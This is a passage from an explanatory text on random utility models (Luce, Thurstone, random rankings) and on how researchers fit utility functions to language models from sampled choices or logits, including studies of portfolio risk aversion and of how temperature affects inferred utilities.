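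μ(A) − μ(B) = 1.414 × 0.613 ≈ 0.87.

The same calculation for other frequencies shows where the two models part:

| Choice frequency of A | Utility gap, Luce | Utility gap, Thurstone (variance 1 each) |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.81 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.29 |

For choice frequencies between 51% and 73%, the Luce model's utility gaps are about 1.13 to 1.15 times the Thurstone model's, so the models differ by little more than a change of unit. They disagree more near certainty, where the gap implied by a 99% choice frequency is 4.6 times the gap implied by 73% in the Luce model, but 3.8 times in the Thurstone model. A claim that one of an agent's preferences is "more than four times as strong" as another can therefore depend on the assumed shape of the noise. Neither model gives a finite gap at 100%.

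The models also predict choices not yet observed. Suppose the agent picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. In both models, the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. The Luce model then predicts that the agent will pick A over C 88.0% of the time, and Thurstone's Case V predicts 89.0%. An experimenter would need thousands of repetitions to tell these predictions apart. Yellott notes that Luce published a table showing how closely the two models agree on choices between two options.

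In *A Poisson Count Race as a Generative Bridge Between Logit and Probit*, Popov explains the resemblance by extending the race. ("Probit" is the usual name for models with normal noise.) If each option's clock has to ring several times before that option wins, the noise is no longer Gumbel. As the required number of rings grows, the noise approaches a normal distribution if it is rescaled to keep its size constant.

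For most purposes, sampling error matters more than the choice between the two models. With 100 answers, a choice frequency of 73% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which corresponds to utility gaps from about 0.6 to 1.5 under the Luce model.

### The unit of utility is the noise

Suppose one multiplies every utility and every noise term by 10. All the totals become 10 times as large, the highest one is still the highest, and the agent makes the same choice on every occasion. In Thurstone's formula the 10 appears above and below the fraction line and cancels:

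(10μ(A) − 10μ(B)) / √(100σ(A)² + 100σ(B)²) = (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²).

Choices therefore show only how large a utility gap is relative to the noise. To get definite numbers, the researcher has to fix the size of the noise by convention. The 0.87 comes from giving each option's noise a variance of 1, and the 1.0 comes from using the standard Gumbel distribution, whose variance is about 1.64.

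This limits comparisons between agents. Suppose a researcher asks two language models about the same ten pairs, and every estimated gap is twice as large for the first model as for the second. The researcher can't tell from the choices whether the first model has preferences that are twice as strong with equal noise, or equally strong preferences with half the noise. Within one model, the researcher can compare the gaps for different pairs only by assuming that the noise is equally large for all of them.

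Noise that affects every option equally also has no effect on choice frequencies. Thurstone gives the example of a judge in a generous mood, who sees more merit than usual in both specimens but still ranks them in the same order. Yellott proves that a Case V model whose noise has the same positive correlation between every pair of options makes the same predictions as one with independent and somewhat smaller noise.

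### A probability distribution over rankings

Thurstone and Luce both assume a specific shape for the noise. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, studied a more general model that covers both. For each choice, the agent draws a ranking of all the options from a fixed probability distribution and picks the highest-ranked option on the menu. The probability of picking A from a menu is the total probability of the rankings that place A above everything else on the menu.

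Take a Luce model in which A has a value of 2, and B and C have values of 1 each. It corresponds to the following distribution:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/4 |
| A, C, B | 1/4 |
| B, A, C | 1/6 |
| C, A, B | 1/6 |
| B, C, A | 1/12 |
| C, B, A | 1/12 |

The agent picks A from all three options with probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, as Luce's formula requires. If the options are only A and B, it picks A whenever A ranks above B, as in the first, second and fourth rows. The probabilities of those rows add up to 2/3.

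A's probability fell from 2/3 to 1/2 when C joined the menu. No distribution over rankings could have made it rise, because every ranking that puts A above both B and C also puts A above B. In a random utility model, adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one already on the menu, a property economists call regularity. Suppose an agent picks A over B 73% of the time, but picks A 80% of the time when the menu also includes a worse version of A, perhaps because A looks good beside it. No random utility model, with any kind of noise, can produce both frequencies.

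Choices between pairs can also refute the general model. Suppose an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 80% of the time. A ranking can satisfy at most two of these comparisons, because all three together would form a cycle. The three probabilities can therefore add up to at most 200% in any mixture of rankings, but here they add up to 240%. Stoye (2019), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, gives a very short proof that if no collection of choice probabilities adds up to more than the best single ranking could achieve, then some distribution over rankings produces all of them.

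The general form contains no utility gaps, because a ranking puts A above B without giving any distance between them. The gaps of 1.0 and 0.87 therefore come partly from the data and partly from the assumed noise. Choice probabilities may not even determine the distribution over rankings. Suppose one agent draws the ranking ABCD or BADC with equal probability, and another draws ABDC or BACD with equal probability. When the first agent prefers A to B, it also prefers C to D, whereas the second agent then prefers D to C. Yet the two agents have the same choice probabilities on every possible menu.

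### Red buses and blue buses

Luce's axiom implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. If the agent picks A over B with odds of 2 to 1, the odds must still be 2 to 1 when C is available, because they equal v(A)/v(B), which does not depend on C.

The economist Gérard Debreu attacked this condition in 1960. As Blavatskyy (2023) recounts, his criticism became known through an example about buses. Suppose a traveller takes the car half the time and a blue bus half the time, so both have the same value in the Luce model. The bus company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical to the blue one. Its value must also be the same, and the Luce model now gives each of the three options a probability of one third. The car's share has dropped from 50% to 33% because somebody painted a bus. It would be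 more sensible for the car to keep its 50% and for the two buses to share the rest:

| Menu | Car | Blue bus | Red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the red bus | 50% | 50% | – |
| After it, in the Luce model | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After it, if colour is irrelevant | 50% | 25% | 25% |

In the last row, the odds of car to blue bus have gone from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

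Replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise doesn't solve the problem. If three options have equal means and independent noise from the same distribution, symmetry means each must be chosen a third of the time, whatever the distribution is. McFadden, who illustrates this with a pony and two bicycles, concludes more generally that any formula that uses only each option's average utility and ignores which options resemble each other will have similar problems.

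The general random utility model does not have this problem. Suppose the traveller draws one of four rankings with equal probability: car, red, blue; car, blue, red; red, blue, car; or blue, red, car. The traveller then chooses the car half the time with or without the red bus, and each bus 25% of the time when both are running. This works because the buses' utilities rise and fall together, so when the traveller feels like taking one bus, the other is nearly as attractive.

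Normal noise can produce the same effect if the noise on the two buses is strongly correlated. Wise and Hausman (1978) built such a model in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* because they found independence of irrelevant alternatives "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". The Luce model's great attraction was that it was easy to compute, whereas in 1976 McFadden had judged the calculations for correlated normal noise impractical for menus of more than four options.

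Yellott gives an example in which the Luce model handles copies well. A person chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then chooses again from five identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same both times. The Luce model has this property because having five times as many of every drink leaves each drink's share unchanged. Yellott proves that, among models with independent noise of a single type, only the one with Gumbel noise has it. The red bus example causes a problem because it adds a copy of only one option.

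An experimenter could make the same mistake with a language model by listing two near-identical answers beside a different third one. The network's softmax doesn't guarantee independence of irrelevant alternatives, because it keeps the odds between two tokens constant only while their logits stay the same. Adding an option changes the prompt, so the network computes new logits. One can write any set of positive probabilities for a single menu as a softmax of their logarithms. The Luce model therefore constrains only how choice probabilities relate across menus, and experimenters have to vary the menu to test it.

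### Whose randomness is it?

Psychologists and economists use the same equations, but have interpreted the random term differently. For Thurstone, it was variation within one person. His law applied "fundamentally to the judgments of a single observer", and in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* he described the ideal data as several hundred judgments of every pair by one observer. He also applied the law to groups in which each judge compared each pair once, but this required the extra assumption that impressions are normally distributed across people. He thought this assumption was safe unless prejudices split the group.

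Economists usually had data on many people who each made one choice, such as how to travel to work. McFadden points out that a model in which one person draws a new utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to one in which an experimenter draws people at random from a population, each with a fixed utility function. If 73% of commuters drive and 27% take the bus, each commuter may have a fixed preference, with 73% preferring to drive. McFadden found this interpretation appealing because it is consistent with the classical theory of rational choice. In an article for Access Magazine, he recalls that he wanted to derive choice probabilities from the way tastes vary across a population. The random term can also represent factors affecting the choice that are missing from the analyst's data. For example, a commuter may drive because a bad knee makes walking to the bus stop painful,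 but the analyst may not know about the knee.

In the economists' interpretation, nobody in the population randomises, so choice probabilities don't conflict with expected-utility theory. They conflict only if the 73% is a single agent's choice probability.

A network that answers one fixed prompt 100 times looks much more like Thurstone's observer than like a population of commuters. The weights and the prompt are the same each time, so the runs that produce A and those that produce B don't differ in taste. The seed does differ between runs, and anyone who knew it could predict every answer, so an economist could call it an unobserved variable. But the seed affects only which answer the sampler picks, not how good A or B is, whereas a commuter's bad knee makes the bus a worse option for that commuter.

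Thurstone's model doesn't fit networks perfectly either. He supposed that the observer's impression of each option fluctuates before the observer compares them. When a network answers with a single letter, the randomness enters only after it has computed its logits. The fit is closer for a network that reasons in writing before it answers. It can write mostly about A's merits in one run and A's drawbacks in the next, so the logits for the final letter differ between runs.

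The economists' reading becomes relevant again when a researcher pools answers to different prompts, because the prompts then take the place of the population. In Foster's matching game, Gemma 4 always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. The pooled answers split 50/50, so a Luce model fitted to them would put the utility gap between Top and Bottom at zero and attribute all the variation to noise. Fitted to each prompt separately, the same model would need an infinite gap, favouring Top for half of the prompts and Bottom for the other half.

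## How are utility functions fitted to language models?

Researchers fit utility functions to language models in two ways. Some sample many answers and infer utilities from how often the model chooses each option, as a psychologist would with a human subject. Others read the model's logits and treat them as the utilities.

### Asking a model to choose between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) sampled 23 language models' choices between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500. The most capable of these models dated from 2024. The outcomes are short sentences such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". Each prompt lists two outcomes as options A and B, asks the model which state of the world it would prefer, and tells it to reply with only the letter.

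In most of the experiments, the researchers sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1. They also swapped the order of the two outcomes, asked again and pooled the counts. A model that always answers "A" therefore chooses each outcome 50% of the time, which the researchers interpret as indifference, though this interpretation is disputed.

They then fitted Thurstone's model with independent noise and a separate mean and variance for every outcome. With 500 outcomes, the model has 1,000 parameters, but choices can determine only 998 of them because the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary.

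The fitting program looks for the means and variances whose predicted probabilities come closest to the observed frequencies. "Closest" requires a loss, a number that measures how bad a set of predictions is. Mazeika and colleagues do not write out the loss they used for this step. The usual choice is cross-entropy,

L = −(the sum over all pairs of f ln p + (1 − f) ln(1 − p)),

where f is the observed frequency for a pair and p is the predicted probability. If a model picks x 70% of the time, that pair adds 0.61 to the loss when the prediction is 70%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 0.76 when it is 90%. If every pair has the same number of answers, the parameters with the lowest cross-entropy are also the ones with the highest likelihood. (The paper does print a cross-entropy loss, but for training a network to give a chosen set of answers.)

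The fit has to combine evidence from many pairs because one pair is often uninformative. Suppose a model picks A over B ten times out of ten. Fitting this pair alone would push the utility gap between A and B towards infinity. Now suppose the model also picks A over C seven times out of ten and C over B eight times out of ten. If each outcome's utility has a variance of 1, those frequencies imply gaps of 0.74 and 1.19, which put A 1.93 above B. The predicted probability of choosing A over B is then 91%, so the model would pick A ten times out of ten in about 41% of experiments. A finite gap is therefore consistent with all three results.

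### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and asking about each pair ten times, with its two outcomes always in the same order, would take more than 1.2 million queries. Mazeika and colleagues ask about a fraction of the pairs, which an algorithm selects in rounds.

The algorithm starts with random pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fits the Thurstone model to the answers. It then finds untried pairs whose fitted means are close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons. It queries a random batch of these, adding other pairs if there are too few, and refits the model to all the data. It stops after a set number of rounds. The researchers report that this gives more accurate utilities than random selection with the same number of queries.

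Questions about close pairs are informative because their answers are hard to predict. Buchanan and Foster state in an appendix that, under the Luce model, the information one answer carries about the utility gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the choice probability. This is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.01 when the language model picks one option 99% of the time, so one answer in the first case carries about as much information as 25 in the second.

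### What the accuracy figure measures

Mazeika and colleagues check the fit by comparing its predictions with choices left out of the fitting. They convert each predicted probability into a predicted winner and each observed frequency into an actual winner, then count how often the two agree.

This measure does not test most of what distinguishes a random utility model from a plain ranking. In Thurstone's formula, the predicted winner is always the outcome with the higher mean, whatever the variances. A prediction of 51% counts as correct even if the language model picks that outcome 99% of the time. A Luce model that ranked the outcomes in the same order would get the same score. High accuracy therefore shows that a single ranking predicts most majority choices, but not that the noise is normally distributed or that the gaps between utilities are the right size.

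Accuracy rises steadily with the scale of the language model. The preferences of larger models also contain fewer cycles, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all triples of outcomes would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. For the largest models, the estimated probability of a cycle is below 1%.

Larger models are also more decisive, which could explain part of the trend. Suppose a small model has a perfectly consistent ranking but picks the better outcome only 55% of the time. In ten answers, the worse outcome wins a majority about 26% of the time, and the two outcomes tie about 23% of the time. Such a model would look incoherent in a small sample even though its underlying probabilities were consistent. Its accuracy would improve with more queries, without any change to the model.

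Mazeika and colleagues also gave networks one outcome at a time, recorded their internal activations, and trained a linear function of those activations to predict each outcome's Thurstone mean and variance. In larger models, utilities from this linear function predicted choices nearly as well as those fitted directly to the choices. The activations therefore contain information about where an outcome ranks even when the network has nothing to compare it with. This makes it less likely that the ranking is merely an effect of the question format, although it doesn't show that the network uses this information when it chooses.

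### Do the gaps mean anything?

The Thurstone model derives utility gaps from choice frequencies and an assumed noise distribution, whereas expected-utility theory derives them from preferences between gambles. The two sets of gaps can disagree, so comparing them is a real test.

Suppose the fit gives $100 a utility of 2 and $0 a utility of 0. A lottery with a 50% chance of each has an expected utility of 1. Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries like this among the options, fitted utilities to them as if they were ordinary outcomes, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with its expected utility. The average gap between the two fell as models became more capable. They found the same trend when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by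 how likely each one is. Without stated probabilities, the gap had a correlation of −0.68 with a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

This is better evidence that the gaps are meaningful than the accuracy figure is, because a ranking alone would not produce it. However, it is only evidence of a trend, and the error could still be large even if it is shrinking.

The researchers also asked questions with free-text answers, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

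Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense", and reject the view that the models only repeat biases in their training data. The coherence they found is evidence against the idea that each answer is an isolated quirk. It is weaker evidence about where the ranking comes from, because a network that had absorbed a widely shared ranking of good and bad outcomes from its training text would also give coherent answers. They also found that the utilities of larger models resemble each other more, and suggest overlapping training data as the reason.

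The paper's most widely quotable result is an "exchange rate" between human lives. For each country, the researchers fitted utilities to outcomes involving different numbers of lives, N, and drew a curve through them:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

They then calculated how many lives in one country have the same utility as a given number in another. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, roughly ten lives in the United States had the same utility as one in Japan.

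If two countries' utility curves have the same slope a and their constants differ by d, the exchange rate between them is exp(d/a). With d = 1.15 and a = 0.5, the rate is about 10 to 1. Yet if the numbers of lives are equal and each outcome has a variance of 1, the model picks the favoured country 79% of the time. With a slope of 1, the same 79% would give a rate of only about 3 to 1. A large ratio can therefore come from a moderate preference between countries combined with a weak response to the number of lives. A model that hardly distinguishes 10 deaths from 100 will have extreme exchange rates whichever country it favours.

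### Preferences about teaching

With a smaller set of outcomes, researchers can query every pair. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, did so for 144 scenarios describing how an AI might behave as a teacher. A panel of education experts helped develop 48 principles, and Autenrieth wrote three scenarios for each: one that follows the principle, one that is neutral and one that goes against it. The 144 scenarios make 10,296 pairs. Autenrieth asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1, in German, to compare each pair ten times at temperature 1, five times in each order.

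Only 22 of 10,000 random triples were cycles. The fitted means predicted the majority choice in 9,554 of the 10,296 pairs (92.79%). Autenrieth included the pairs used for fitting in this calculation, so the figure measures how well the utilities summarise the data more than how well they predict new choices. The model had 288 parameters, which limited how much it could overfit individual answers.

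GPT-5.1 gave the same answer all ten times in about 74% of the pairs. Another 10% split exactly five to five, as they would if a model always picked the option listed first. Because most choices are unanimous, the estimated utility gap between two distant scenarios depends on chains of closer comparisons and on the assumed shape of the noise.

The utilities ranged from +6.62, for an AI that adapts automatically to a learner's visual impairment, to −9.65, for one that portrays Western culture as superior. GPT-5.1 also favoured scenarios in which the AI attends to learners' emotions, a subject on which the experts disagreed. Autenrieth takes this as a sign that the model takes a definite position where people have no consensus. The order of the scenarios supports that reading even without the exact utilities.

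### Do fitted utilities affect how well a model works?

If a fitted utility function describes what a language model wants, the model might work harder for outcomes with higher utility. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, using seven language models and four kinds of outcome: lives saved in different religious groups, lives saved in different animal species, lives saved in different nationalities, and the adoption of various policies. They fitted a Thurstone model for each combination of language model and kind of outcome. All 28 fits passed their threshold of 85% accuracy on held-out choices. The lowest accuracy was 88.9% and the average was 94.4%.

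The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated from Chinese into English. The prompt presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once with a prize from the top third of its own ranking of outcomes and once with a prize from the bottom third. Three language models, which were not shown the prizes, judged which piece was better.

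Across 8,400 comparisons, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

The judges could detect differences in effort. When Zhou and Ackerman added an exhortation about the importance of doing well, the piece won 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised the win rate to 61.2%. The models didn't ignore the prize entirely. When winning would fund something harmful, their work beat their work with no prize only 40.5% of the time. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful causes Zhou and Ackerman picked, so this drop may come from that training.

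The models were evidently not doing their best, since the exhortation improved their work even though the prize in that experiment was a healthcare project at a children's hospital. This counts against one defence of the fitted utilities, which is that effort may be no burden to a language model, so it would work equally hard for high-ranked and low-ranked prizes. An agent that finds effort no burden should do its best for any prize it values at all, and most of the low-ranked prizes still involved saving lives.

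The result is compatible with the free-text answers that Mazeika and colleagues collected. A model that names a painting to save is still choosing between outcomes, just without the letters A and B, whereas in the competition it has to connect the outcome to the quality of an unrelated piece of writing. The fitted utilities seem to predict what a model will say when asked to choose, but they don't describe a goal that it pursues by whatever means are available. The confidence interval doesn't rule out a small effect of up to about four percentage points.

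### Reading utilities from the logits

Sampling is a roundabout way to learn about a network that one can open up. Buchanan and Foster start from a proposition that restates the link between Gumbel noise and the softmax with the temperature τ included. For a prompt x, the sampler in effect picks the token with the highest value of

Uᵢ = uᵢ(x) + τεᵢ,

where uᵢ(x) is the logit of token i and εᵢ is independent standard Gumbel noise. They call the logits a "systematic utility index". In research on people, the fixed part of a random utility has to be inferred from choices, whereas here a researcher can read it off after running the network once.

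In the experiment, the model chooses between two investment portfolios. Each prompt describes them by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and ends with "I choose Option", so that the next token is A or B. The researchers record the logits of those two labels.

Labels are not portfolios, however, and a network may favour a label for its own sake. Buchanan and Foster therefore show every pair a second time with the labels swapped. Let Δu be the logit of A minus the logit of B in the original prompt, and Δu′ the same difference after the swap. The position-corrected gap is

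Δz = ½(Δu − Δu′).

Suppose the contents of the first portfolio are worth 1.5 logits more than those of the second, and the label A adds 0.5. In the original prompt, the difference is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. After the swap, A labels the less valuable portfolio, so the difference is −1.5 + 0.5 = −1. Subtracting the second difference from the first and halving the result gives (2 − (−1)) / 2 = 1.5, which is the difference due to the contents alone.

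Correcting the logits can give a very different answer from pooling choices over both orders. If the better portfolio's contents add 1 logit and the favoured label adds 5, a model at temperature 1 picks the better portfolio 99.8% of the time in one order and 1.8% in the other. The pooled frequency is 51%, which looks like near indifference. The corrected logit gap is 1, which corresponds to picking the better portfolio 73% of the time.

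To get from gaps to preferences, Buchanan and Foster assume that a logit is a linear function of an underlying utility V. In a given prompt, it equals κV plus a constant that is the same for every option, and κ is the same in all prompts. They also assume a particular form for V:

V = μ − βR, where R = μ² + σ².

Here μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and R is the expected squared return. This is the expected utility of an investor who values a return of x at x − βx². A positive β means that the investor is risk-averse. The position-corrected gap between two portfolios should then be

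Δz = κΔμ − κβΔR,

where Δμ and ΔR are the differences in μ and R. An ordinary linear regression of Δz on Δμ and ΔR gives two slopes. The slope on Δμ is the estimate of κ, and minus the slope on ΔR divided by the slope on Δμ is the estimate of β.

They could read the logits this way for seven models with public weights. For five commercial models, they estimated κ and β from repeated answers by maximum likelihood, using the Luce formula for the choice probabilities.

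### Twelve models choose portfolios

Before estimating β, Buchanan and Foster checked whether the choices were consistent enough to describe with a utility function. Their monotonicity test uses pairs in which one portfolio has a higher return and a lower risk. All twelve models scored 1.000, so after the position correction they always gave the better portfolio the higher probability.

For transitivity, they took triples in which a model favours a over b and b over c, and counted how often it also favours a over c. Random answers would score 0.5 on this measure. Eleven models scored at least 0.957, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. (The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score, but its table includes the lower one.)

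Independence of irrelevant alternatives held much less well. The researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both others in return and risk, and measured how much the odds between the original two changed. Their index is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they change by a factor of three. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4, which corresponds to the odds changing about fifteenfold, to 0.920 for the smaller Llama model.

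| Model | Source of the estimates | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | κ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | Logits | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | Logits | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | Logits | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | Logits | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | Logits | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.008 |
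| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Logits | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | Logits | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Choices | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Choices | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | Choices | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | Choices | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Choices for κ and β | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 |

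The independence scores of the Claude and GPT models are probably a little too low, because the index counts any change in the odds as a violation, and odds estimated from a limited number of answers always fluctuate. This sampling error does not affect models whose logits the researchers could read, including Gemma 4, which has the lowest score of all.

Every model has a positive β and is therefore risk-averse by this measure, but β varies enough between models to affect their decisions. For example, suppose one portfolio has a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and a riskier one has 14% and 40%. The riskier portfolio's return is 4 points higher and its R is 796 higher, so an investor should prefer it only if β is below 4/796, or about 0.005. According to the estimates, the 8B version of Qwen 3 would pick the riskier portfolio about 62% of the time at temperature 1, and Ministral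 3 about 38%.

The estimates of κ vary much more, by a factor of almost forty. With a larger κ, the same difference in V has a greater effect on the logits, so the model chooses more consistently at a given temperature. The scale of V is a convention, so the estimates don't imply that Gemma 4 values money forty times as much as Llama does.

Buchanan and Foster also tested their estimator on known preferences. They trained the smaller Llama model to have a β of either 0.0001 or 0.0045, then estimated β from portfolio pairs that had not appeared in training. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.004560, respectively. Buchanan and Foster report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but each estimate is more than three of their reported standard errors from its target. The estimator still came close to the correct values for a network deliberately given a utility function, but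 this test does not show whether an ordinary network has one.

### Are the logits really utilities?

The proposition about Gumbel noise holds for every softmax. When the Qwen model wrote about Richard Feynman, it had logits for the tokens that begin "Queens" and "New York City". By the same proposition, these logits are utilities to which the sampler adds random noise. But they reflect how the model continues a biography, and nobody would infer from them that it wants Feynman to have been born in Queens.

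Because any softmax satisfies Luce's axiom within a single prompt, researchers can test the utility interpretation only by comparing prompts. The interpretation implies that a portfolio keeps the same V when the other portfolio, the labels, the wording or the length of the menu changes. Buchanan and Foster recognise the need to compare prompts, and their tests of transitivity and independence both do so. The high transitivity scores support a stable order of portfolios, but the low independence scores are evidence against stable distances between them, which the logits were supposed to reveal directly.

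Other checks in their appendices are relevant to the assumption that κ is constant. For the main estimates, they selected pairs with large and varied differences in return and risk. When they drew pairs at random instead, the estimates of κ rose by 7% to 47% for all seven models with readable logits. This is expected if logit gaps grow more slowly than utility gaps when the portfolios are far apart. The estimates of β changed by at most about 12%, so the ratio of the two slopes depends less on how the pairs are chosen than the scale does.

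Rewording the question had a greater effect on β. With the options laid out as a compact table, the smaller Llama model's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to risk neutrality. With the original wording, Ministral 3 had the highest β of the twelve models, 0.0114, but its β was only 0.0043 with either of the two alternatives. Gemma 4 stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across all the wordings. Risk aversion looks like a stable trait in some of these models but depends heavily on the prompt in others. Differences between models are therefore hard to interpret unless each model is tested with several wordings.

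Reading the logits has a clear advantage over sampling because it separates sampling noise from misfit, which a random term usually combines. A surprising sampled choice may come from the sampler or from a utility function that doesn't fit. Logits are computed before sampling, so apart from rounding errors, whatever the regression leaves unexplained is misfit. In the main experiment, the quadratic formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variance in the corrected gaps. On random pairs, where the portfolios differ less, it explained between 48% and 71%. Asking the same questions again would not reduce the unexplained variance. A better formula for V might, but there may be no formula that fits every prompt.

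The same reasoning casts doubt on the separate variances in the Thurstone fits. At a fixed temperature, the sampler adds Gumbel noise of the same scale to every token. So when the model answers with a single letter, the sampler can't explain why "You receive a kayak" would get a larger fitted variance than "You receive $10". The extra variance must come from how the logits change from one pair to another. For example, an outcome might rank high beside some alternatives and low beside others.

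These logit measurements all apply to answers that a model gives immediately. In a side experiment, Buchanan and Foster had four models reason in writing before answering. κ increased in all four, most in the smaller Llama model, where it rose from 0.039 to 0.182. The preference for one label over the other also grew stronger in all four, while β fell in two and rose in two.

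## What does changing the temperature do to an inferred utility function?

Changing a language model's temperature doesn't change the network. If the model answers with a single token, the change only rescales the utilities a researcher infers. But it can change which option the model seems to prefer if the model writes several tokens before reaching an answer.

### When the answer is one token

Suppose a network gives option A a logit of a and option B a logit of b. Dividing one softmax probability by the other cancels their shared denominator and leaves

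p(A)/p(B) = exp(a/T) / exp(b/T) = exp((a − b)/T).

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

ln(p(A)/p(B)) = (a − b)/T.

At temperature T, the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the gap between their logits divided by T. A researcher who fits the Luce model to these choices takes the log-odds as the utility gap. Since T is the same for every pair of options, doubling it halves every inferred gap.

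For example, let A, B and C have logits of 3, 2 and 0, and suppose they keep these logits in every pairwise question:

| Temperature | A over B | B over C | Inferred gap, A to B | Inferred gap, B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 73% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 98% | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 10 | 20 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | infinite | infinite |

At every temperature above zero, A ranks above B, B ranks above C, and the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. The unit of utility is a convention in expected-utility theory, so the utility functions inferred at different temperatures are equivalent and rank every lottery over A, B and C in the same order.

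Ratios of gaps don't depend on the temperature either. Buchanan and Foster's measure of risk aversion, β, is a ratio of two regression slopes, so dividing all the logits by 2 would halve κ but leave β unchanged. The "exchange rate" between lives in two countries also stays the same, because it depends on the ratio of two fitted numbers that shrink by the same factor.

In the Thurstone model, changing the temperature also changes the ratio between utility gaps, because normal noise has a slightly different shape from the noise in a softmax. If a researcher applies the model to each pair in the table, with a variance of 1 for every option, the second gap is 1.97 times the first at temperature 2, 1.91 times at temperature 1 and 1.78 times at temperature 0.5, even though the logits are fixed.

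At temperature zero, the model picks A over B and B over C every time, so the frequencies no longer show which preference is stronger. In practice, this information is lost before the temperature reaches zero. At temperature 0.1, an experimenter who asked each question 100 times would almost certainly get 100 identical answers to each.

The experimenter can still recover the proportions at temperature zero by asking about lotteries. Suppose the model scores lotteries by expected utility, and A, B and C have utilities of 3, 2 and 0. It will choose B for certain over a lottery that gives A with probability q and C otherwise, as long as 3q is below 2. If the experimenter gradually raises q, the choice switches at two-thirds, which shows that B lies two-thirds of the way from C to A. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory defines utility gaps this way. The method needs no randomness in the model's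 choices, but it does require the model to evaluate lotteries by expected utility.

### Is one model more decisive than another?

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models choose between outcomes with more confidence on average, and interpreted this as a sign that their preferences are becoming more complete. But average confidence depends on the temperature. Suppose every log-odds at temperature 1 is twice as large for one model as for another. Running the first model at temperature 2 would make it choose with the same frequencies as the second at temperature 1. Halving the second model's temperature would instead make it look as decisive as the first at temperature 1, but it would be odd to say that this made its preferences more complete.

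The two networks still differ in confidence at the same temperature, and this matters for predicting their choices. Ratios of utility gaps are safer for comparing preferences. If one model's gap between B and C is five times its gap between A and B, and the other model's is twice its gap between A and B, no choice of temperatures will make the two ratios equal.

All this assumes that the researcher computes the log-odds separately for each prompt. Many experiments instead swap the order of the options and pool the answers. Suppose the better option's content adds 1 to its logit, and the label "A" adds 2 to the logit of whichever option carries it. At temperature 1, the model picks the better option 95% of the time when it is labelled "A" and 27% when it isn't, so the pooled frequency is 61%. At temperature zero, the model always picks "A", so the pooled frequency is 50% and the model appears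 indifferent between the options.

### When the answer takes several tokens

Now suppose a model recommends one of three hotels, a, b or c, after an opening remark. At temperature 1, it starts with a remark about comfort (X) 60% of the time and a remark about price (Y) 40% of the time. After X, it recommends a with probability 0.55 and b with probability 0.45. After Y, it always recommends c. For simplicity, treat each remark and each recommendation as one token. The probabilities of the three answers are

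- a: 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33
- b: 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27
- c: 0.4 × 1 = 0.40

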